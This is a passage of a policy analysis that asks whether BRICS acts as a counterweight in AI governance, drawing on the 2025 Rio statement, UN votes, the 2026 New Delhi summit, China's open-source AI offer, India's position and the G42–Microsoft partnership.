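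A month later, the BRICS foreign ministers met in New York, chaired by India as host of the next summit. They "reaffirmed their commitment" to implementing the Rio statement and welcomed the two new UN bodies (BRICS, 2025). Their single paragraph on AI covers sovereignty, trustworthy systems, access to resources and help for developing countries. It does not mention open source, copyright, bias audits or AGI, and it includes no plan for acting together in the UN bodies.

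In December TASS quoted Ryabkov as saying he would "hesitate to say" that common BRICS standards on AI were emerging, because "they have not yet been fully defined". He added that all the members were interested and were working to bring their approaches closer. In the same interview, PIR Center's *The Greatest Common Denominator*, he called the long leaders' declarations of Kazan and Rio "a de facto roadmap for practical work". He had every reason to present BRICS as productive, which makes his caution about AI more believable.

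The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had objected to the panel as an overreach by the UN. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that Russia, China and European countries voted in favour. No BRICS member opposed the panel or abstained, but so few countries did that this is little evidence of coordination. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, while China and Iran also spoke for themselves. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, citing ties to a state-owned bank. The UN summary mentions no reply from Russia's BRICS partners.

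In May 2026 BRICS ministers again expressed support for implementing the Rio statement, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The foreign ministers met in New Delhi that month but could not agree on a joint statement. They were divided over the war in Iran, and India issued a chair's text instead, as *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026) notes.

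The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, exactly a year after the Rio summit. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Developing countries presented a common position there through the Group of 77 and China, rather than through BRICS, with Uruguay again speaking for the group (Group of 77, 2026). Much of the position would have fitted into the Rio statement. It described the UN as the most legitimate forum and supported respect for national sovereignty, human oversight and safeguards against bias. The group went further than the BRICS leaders had on money, asking for voluntary financing to become an integral part of AI governance.

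Russia and Iran spoke for themselves. Richardson, who attended, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2* that Russia praised open-source models and equal access, both themes of the Rio statement, and mentioned its part in a "Friends of AI" group alongside Zambia. Iran proposed five regional initiatives, including an AI academy. Neither Richardson's notes nor the briefing by Tanner and colleagues mentions a BRICS position. The members may have consulted in private or worked through the Group of 77, and accounts of a two-day meeting are bound to leave things out.

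Even so, the overlap between the two groups is awkward for BRICS. Nine of its eleven members belong to the Group of 77, and China joins the group's statements, so Russia is the only BRICS member not represented there. A separate BRICS position would have added only Russia to a coalition of more than 130 countries, unless BRICS members had agreed on something that the larger group could not. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. It will be in New York in May 2027, when China is due to chair BRICS.

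## The New Delhi summit of 2026 and the claim that BRICS is a counterweight

The New Delhi summit of 12 and 13 September 2026 is the best test so far of whether BRICS acts as a counterweight to Western-led AI governance. China arrived with specific offers, and the members had a year beforehand to build on the Rio statement. To be a counterweight, the members would have to agree on something that Western governments do not already accept, and act on it together.

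### What Xi offered and what the leaders adopted

On the second day Xi proposed five initiatives, on AI, trade and investment, digital industry, smart manufacturing and the training of skilled people, as 朱 reported in *Xi proposes initiatives on 'greater BRICS' cooperation* (2026). The main AI proposal was an open-source community for BRICS countries, and China would lead it, according to Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). China would work with the other members to develop and apply large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and would run seminars and training courses. Xi also invited them to join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which already had nearly 30 member countries, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*.

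Anyone can download the Chinese models without joining anything, as with Russia's open models, so the offer is mainly useful for the engineers and teachers who might come with it. The reports mention courses but no processors or budget.

The leaders had adopted the New Delhi Declaration by consensus the day before, after negotiations over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates about the war in their region (Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026)). The declaration did not explicitly endorse Xi's offers. Timing explains part of this, since Xi did not make them until Sunday, although Chinese diplomats could have negotiated an endorsement into the draft beforehand. But China had proposed WAICO fourteen months earlier, so the declaration could easily have included a sentence endorsing it.

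Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that the leaders called for cooperation to improve access to AI resources, promote trustworthy technology, support AI science and reduce risks. They also recommitted to implementing the Rio statement. They congratulated India on its AI Impact Summit of February 2026, but only acknowledged the World AI Conference that China held in Shanghai in July.

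The New Delhi text also seems to restore wording that the leaders had weakened in the main Rio declaration, which is a small gain for the poorer members. In Webindia123's paraphrase, the future should be equitable as well as prosperous for all countries, "especially" those of the Global South.

AI also comes up in passages on particular sectors. The leaders encouraged their intellectual property offices to cooperate on AI and repeated the call for fair payment to rights holders. They recognised a risk that AI models might misappropriate or misrepresent knowledge and heritage that training data barely covers. They also welcomed a discussion paper on AI and the green economy. None of these passages creates a joint AI programme or a fund, although India's year as chair involved more than 400 meetings in thirty cities, according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026*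 (2026).

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, backed China's plan, according to the headline of Patel's *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (2026). India had not responded when Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) reported the offer and presented it as China's answer to American restrictions.

### WAICO and the United Nations

WAICO appears to duplicate UN efforts, which the Rio leaders wanted to avoid. But China says WAICO complements the UN, as the Rio statement allows other frameworks to do.

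China can also point to the leaders who attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026. They included the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of Kazakhstan and prime minister of Thailand, both BRICS partner countries, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Guterres's presence suggests that the UN did not regard the meeting as hostile, although secretaries-general attend many events they do not endorse.

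Whether China's answer is convincing depends on what WAICO does. If it trains officials and helps countries build data centres, it will overlap little with the UN's Global Dialogue, which is a forum for talks. If it writes its own principles or technical standards, governments will have to reconcile them with the UN's, and small foreign ministries will have to staff another forum. WAICO would also represent far fewer countries than the 163 that sent delegations to the Dialogue.

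### India between Washington and Beijing

In a speech published by PMIndia, Modi told the other leaders at the 2025 Rio summit that India would host an AI Impact Summit and asked them to take an active part. The AI summit was separate from BRICS. It was the fourth in the series that Britain began at Bletchley Park, and the first in the Global South, according to BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative* (2026).

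Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that 88 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, supported the summit's declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 countries and international organisations. Few diplomatic texts on AI have had both American and Chinese support, and the United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris.

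The signatories gave up very little by signing the declaration. They committed to "promoting voluntary, non-binding frameworks", according to the Emirati newspaper The National (2026). At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*). Experts criticised the declaration for its lack of concrete pledges, but that lack also allowed the United States to sign.

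Much of the BRICS leaders' AI passage in September followed the outline of the February text. Bhavsar lists that text's themes as including wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth and science. The BRICS leaders called for access to AI resources, trustworthy technology, growth and AI science. India chaired both meetings and probably reused its own language. The United States had therefore endorsed much of what BRICS adopted on AI, and that part can hardly challenge Washington. The clearest exception is the renewed commitment to the Rio statement, which gives the UN a central role.

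India has practical reasons for staying on good terms with both sides. It banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on the border. American companies are among the largest investors in its AI industry, and in October 2025 Google promised about $15 billion for an AI hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh. But India is willing to use Chinese software on its own terms. In January 2025 its technology minister said India would host models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers. Because India can run Chinese models itself, it has less need to join a community led by China.

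India also has its own digital systems to export. After the BRICS leaders adopted the declaration, Modi named AI and "Digital Public Infrastructure" among the areas where BRICS would deepen cooperation (IANS's *New Delhi Declaration reflects confidence in BRICS that is wider in reach* (2026)). The second term covers systems such as India's national digital identity and instant payments, which India has promoted to other developing countries for years.

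### The case for a counterweight

Supporters often start with the size of the BRICS economies. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, puts their share of world output at about 40 percent, well above Jiang's 28 percent. The higher figure probably adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which is sensible when comparing living standards. But AI chips cost about the same in dollars everywhere, so the lower figure is a better guide to how much the members could spend on them.

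A better argument is that BRICS has shifted the discussion of AI towards access. Jiang Qingquan, of Xiamen University of Technology, says in China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) that global discussions have fixated on security risks and neglected the development gap. In this account, the Rio statement forces other governments to ask how every country can get AI before they discuss how to regulate it. Many developing countries share the complaint, but the Group of 77 also makes it, on behalf of far more countries than BRICS. The AI Impact Summit also gave access a prominent place in a text that Western governments signed. BRICS may have contributed to this, but it is hard to say how much.

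In the same article Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher in Shanghai, argues that the members' strengths complement each other. China has a complete AI industry and open models, Russia and India have talent, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have many uses for AI. China and Brazil can also supply clean energy. A joint project could draw on these strengths, but none yet exists on any scale. The China-BRICS centre in Shanghai, the most active body in the field, mainly arranges contacts and courses. An expert there said it had held 55 events matching companies with partners and had trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries, an average of fewer than two per country.

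The most promising development was the agreement BRICS members signed in Bengaluru in July 2026 to collaborate on standardisation, including AI standards. This could matter more than a leaders' declaration. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies vote on drafts, and a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If forty countries voted, eleven BRICS members voting together could block a draft, and its supporters would have to negotiate. However, China Daily reports no commitment to vote together, and members whose companies sell different products will often want different standards.

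Scholars at RUDN University in Moscow make a more philosophical case that BRICS can offer a third path for AI governance, based on "overlapping consensus". The American philosopher John Rawls used this term for an agreement that people with very different beliefs each support for their own reasons. On this view, China and Brazil need not share a political system to agree that countries should have a say in AI rules, or that AI should serve development.

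This describes the Rio statement well, but members run into difficulty when they have to apply its principles. China and Brazil can both support sovereignty, yet their different reasons for doing so lead to different decisions about who may see a citizen's data or when the state may block a service. An overlapping consensus can produce a common text, and perhaps common votes at the UN, but it is less likely to produce common rules.

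### Where the members differ

In the report from Fudan University, Jiang, who favours closer cooperation, lists the main divisions: different laws, different ideas of sovereignty and three degrees of reliance on Western technology.

China, Brazil and India take very different legal approaches to AI. China introduced binding rules for public chatbots and other generative AI services in 2023. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does. In November 2025, India chose to publish guidelines and rely on its existing laws. A common BRICS rule on, say, testing chatbots before release would require at least one of these governments to change its approach.

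All the members defend digital sovereignty, but they use it for different purposes. For China and Russia, it includes state control over what people can read online. Brazil has used it to make foreign companies obey its courts. In 2024, its Supreme Court blocked the social network X for several weeks after the company defied the court's orders. The Emirates are more concerned with having powerful computers on their own soil, even if the chips are American.

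BRICS membership has not stopped governments from joining Western initiatives either. Six current members signed the Bletchley declaration, as did Nigeria, now a partner country. Russia, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran did not, but Britain had invited only a limited group of governments, so a missing signature does not show that a country objected. The Emirates will host the 2028 AI summit, according to The National, which will make them the second BRICS member to lead a series that began in Britain.

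Supporters could reply that this is how influence grows, and that a developing country can change the summit's agenda by hosting it, as India did. But India did not need BRICS to do that, so its example is an argument for taking part in the existing process.

The West is also divided. The United States rejects global governance of AI, while European countries voted with Russia and China for the members of the UN's scientific panel. On the role of the UN, BRICS and the EU are closer to each other than either is to the United States.

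### G42 and Microsoft

Dependence on Western technology is easiest to see in the Emirates. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 had used equipment from China's Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared that advanced American chips, or the knowledge of how to use them, might reach China through G42, so they pressed the company to remove the Chinese equipment.

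G42 had to choose between American and Chinese technology, because American suppliers had the best chips and the US government controlled their export. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. In April 2024, less than four months after the Emirates joined BRICS, Microsoft announced that it would invest 1.5 billion dollars in G42 and take a seat on its board. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security.

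The relationship has grown since then. The United States and the Emirates are working together on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and The National lists Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies that have invested in or formed partnerships with the Emirati AI industry. In November 2025 the US government approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. It approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi company.

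The Emirates can still sign every BRICS text on AI, since the texts create no duties. But they would probably risk their supply of American processors if they put Huawei ones in the same data centres. When a BRICS position conflicts with an American export condition, the condition is likely to prevail, because the United States can stop the next shipment and BRICS has nothing comparable to withhold.

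The Emirates have more freedom with software. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Emirates can therefore run models of Chinese origin on American-approved hardware. This is a good sign for Xi's open-source offer, but it also shows that members can benefit from Chinese models without siding with China.

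### Safety, access and China's strongest models

Critics complained that the New Delhi text ignored AI companies' own calls to slow development. The counterargument is that access comes first for countries without frontier laboratories. Slowing development of the most advanced models would do nothing for a clinic with no internet connection, and many governments would see it as rich countries denying others the technology they already have.

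The benefits these countries hope for are often ordinary. In a joint statement, the BRICS science academies describe farming tools that could raise yields while using less water and pesticide (Indian National Science Academy [INSA], 2026), none of which requires the most powerful model in the world.

But the reply does not fit China, which has frontier laboratories, and it is incomplete even for the others. A country without such a laboratory can still suffer a cyberattack carried out with another country's AI, and it may have fewer people able to repair the damage. So it has an interest in how carefully the leading companies work.

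Ramaphosa made much the same connection in New Delhi. He proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, with mandatory reporting of serious incidents and "progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases", according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). In the same sentence he asked for investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. The Rio statement contains neither incident reporting nor safeguards tied to capability, and no reported passage of the New Delhi declaration includes his proposal. If the members had adopted it, BRICS would have had a distinctive position on the most capable systems, which the US government might well have opposed.

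Beijing may be moving towards limits of its own. Official commentary around the summit indicated that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of its models, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform. Caution is reasonable because a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, and users can often train away the safeguards. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use and cut off someone who is planning an attack.

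Such limits would make Xi's open-source offer less generous. Many members would hardly notice at first, because a university with a few processors cannot run the largest models anyway and would still have older or smaller ones. The loss would grow as the gap between the strongest models and the open ones widened. A Brazilian company that needed the strongest models' features would have to buy them as a service from China, on terms that Beijing could change. Limits might still be the right decision, and they would partly meet Ramaphosa's call for stronger safeguards, but China would be setting them alone.
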